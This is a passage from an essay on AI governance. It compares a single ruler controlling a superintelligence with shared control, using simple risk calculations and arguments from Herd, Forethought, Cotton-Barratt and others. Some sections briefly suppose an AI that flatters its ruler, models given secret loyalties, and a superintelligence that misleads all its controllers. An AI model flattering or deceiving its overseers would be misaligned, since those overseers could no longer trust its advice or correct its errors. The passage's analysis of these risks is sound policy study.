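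However, the chance that at least one of the five is malevolent is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. Suppose such a person always wins if shared control collapses, because he will do things that the others won't. If c is the chance that shared control ever collapses, a malevolent person ends up in sole control with probability 0.23c. This is lower than the 5 per cent risk from a single ruler chosen at random as long as c is below about 22 per cent. If the yearly risk of collapse starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, c is 18 per cent, and shared control is slightly safer. If the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent, collapse is certain in the end, and shared control is more than four times as dangerous.

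The fear that contests reward ruthlessness is a reason to settle on a single ruler early, but only if the partners can choose one without a contest. Nobody proposes to choose the ruler at random. If the five compete for sole control now, the ruthless candidate has the same advantage as in a later contest, and the risk is 23 per cent immediately. Shared control is then safer if it has any chance of lasting. A ruthless candidate would also try to turn any other selection process into a contest.

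How strongly such contests select for bad character is uncertain. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks the effect could be very strong, because people willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that people in positions of power are probably substantially more likely than others to behave malevolently.

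Herd accepts that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful, but thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most others. He adds that many leaders rise because others see them as trustworthy. This may be truer of elections and promotions than of a secret seizure of power, in which the plotter needs few supporters. Davidson also partly supports Herd's main argument, saying that a ruthless person often harms others to get something and might behave better once he rules the world and has everything he wants.

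### Who can correct a mistake

A single ruler can reverse a bad decision immediately, but only after recognising that it was bad. Herd treats many of the disasters of past dictatorships, such as Mao's campaign against sparrows, as failures of knowledge that a superintelligent adviser would prevent. But Mao had better information than he used. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies that were causing a famine. Mao removed him from office, and the famine continued until 1961.

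cousin_it expects rulers to want an AI that agrees with them. Herd replies that a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter its ruler by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. Yet he accepts that leaders tend to avoid people who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this could lead them to request an AI that does the same.

Herd also relies on the ruler having a very long time in which to change his mind. A reader of the debate pointed out that even if the ruler has some chance each day of asking the AI to help him become a better person, he might first make a request that ends his interest in the question, such as asking to be freed from doubt. If each request has a 1 per cent chance of coming in any year, he makes the wrong one first half the time, and more time for reflection doesn't help after that. The survival calculation therefore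 also applies to the ruler's willingness to learn.

When control is shared, a bad order goes through only if several people make the same mistake or give in to the same temptation. Forethought argues that if one government in a multinational project becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But co-controllers can also block the repeal of a bad order.

Eubanks distinguishes two ways to survive, being many and being smart. A species consists of many varied individuals, so it can lose some to an unexpected danger and continue. A single entity has to foresee every fatal danger, so it has to keep improving its predictions. Parties who share control of one superintelligence have varied opinions, but they all depend on one machine. If it misleads all of them, or if they approve a fatal order, they have no second system to help them recover. His argument therefore supports having several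 separate systems more than having a committee in charge of one.

### Checks inside one project

Replacing several projects with one removes some outside checks. Forethought's 2024 note finds that a single Western project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and that its leaders could probably install secret loyalties more easily without anyone noticing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI.

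The designers could try to replace these checks by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to fund political lobbying or invest in the media. Forethought thinks such rules would be less robust than competition, because a company that ignores its competitors may go out of business, whereas a project that has grown powerful enough can change its rules. Forethought is very uncertain, but concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance. It also thinks that having a good version of either arrangement matters much more than whether there is one project or several.

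In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) gives a reason for outside checks that contradicts Herd's view of secure power. He argues that people behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Someone with enough power no longer feels that pressure, hears less criticism, and can more easily act on selfish wishes. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that an absolute ruler would at least no longer have to do wrong to gain power. His essay deliberately presents only the case against centralisation.

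Cotton-Barratt and Herd agree that people respond to their circumstances, but Herd thinks people behave worst when they fear rivals, while Cotton-Barratt thinks they do so when no one can object. Shared control might protect against both dangers if the partners depended on each other but could not remove each other. If they could remove each other, each would have rivals to fear, and people outside the group still could not punish any of them.

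Cotton-Barratt also advises against letting any one person gain too much control over who else holds power in the institution, as Stalin did through party appointments.

Several projects would give their leaders more reason to behave well, since each could expose and punish the others. Cotton-Barratt notes, though, that the leaders might collude. Having several projects would also bring back Herd's fear that whoever attacks first will win. Co-controllers of one system avoid some of that danger, but they lose the independent systems that could check theirs.

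### What a delay is worth

Even if shared control is certain to collapse one day, it may be worth having until then. With a constant yearly risk of 1 per cent, it lasts 100 years on average. Suppose each year of shared control is worth 1 to someone, each year after its collapse is worth nothing, and a benefit that comes a year later counts for 0.97 times as much. Shared control then provides

0.03/(1 − 0.97 × 0.99) = 0.76

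of the value that it would provide if it lasted forever. For this person, three-quarters of what is at stake comes before the collapse.

Someone who gives all future years equal weight, however, would value a delay mainly if it improves what comes next, such as by giving the partners time to make their agreement more secure, because a century is almost nothing compared with the millions of years that might follow. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of collapse and a 2 per cent chance that the partners set up an arrangement that none of them can break. They would then reach the lasting arrangement before collapse two times out of three. If the chance of setting it up were only 0.1 per cent a year, they would succeed about one time in eleven.

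Forethought favours an explicitly temporary arrangement for this reason. It expects people to design a much better permanent government after more thought, with help from advanced AI. In the meantime, each country would have a fixed number of votes. If votes depended on population, a country could take over by creating digital citizens faster than the others. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations change, which would give faster-growing countries a reason to demand new terms.

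Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work suggests that the partners should also consider how quickly they develop the system during a delay. In their simplest model, risk depends only on the current level of technology, so moving faster through a dangerous stage lowers the total risk. If a stage carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of collapse, spending ten years in it carries a total risk of nearly 10 per cent, while spending five years carries about 5 per cent. Under this assumption, partners who freeze development halfway might choose the most dangerous option, because staying at a dangerous stage indefinitely would eventually be fatal.

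But the risk could come from each new version rather than from each year. If ten new versions each give one partner a 1 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead, the total risk is again nearly 10 per cent, whether the partners release them over five years or fifty. A slower pace is safer if the partners need the time between releases to inspect each version and adjust their safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace, and faster technological progress then reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. The partners would be in a similar position if their AI improved every month but their governments took years to agree on how to inspect it.
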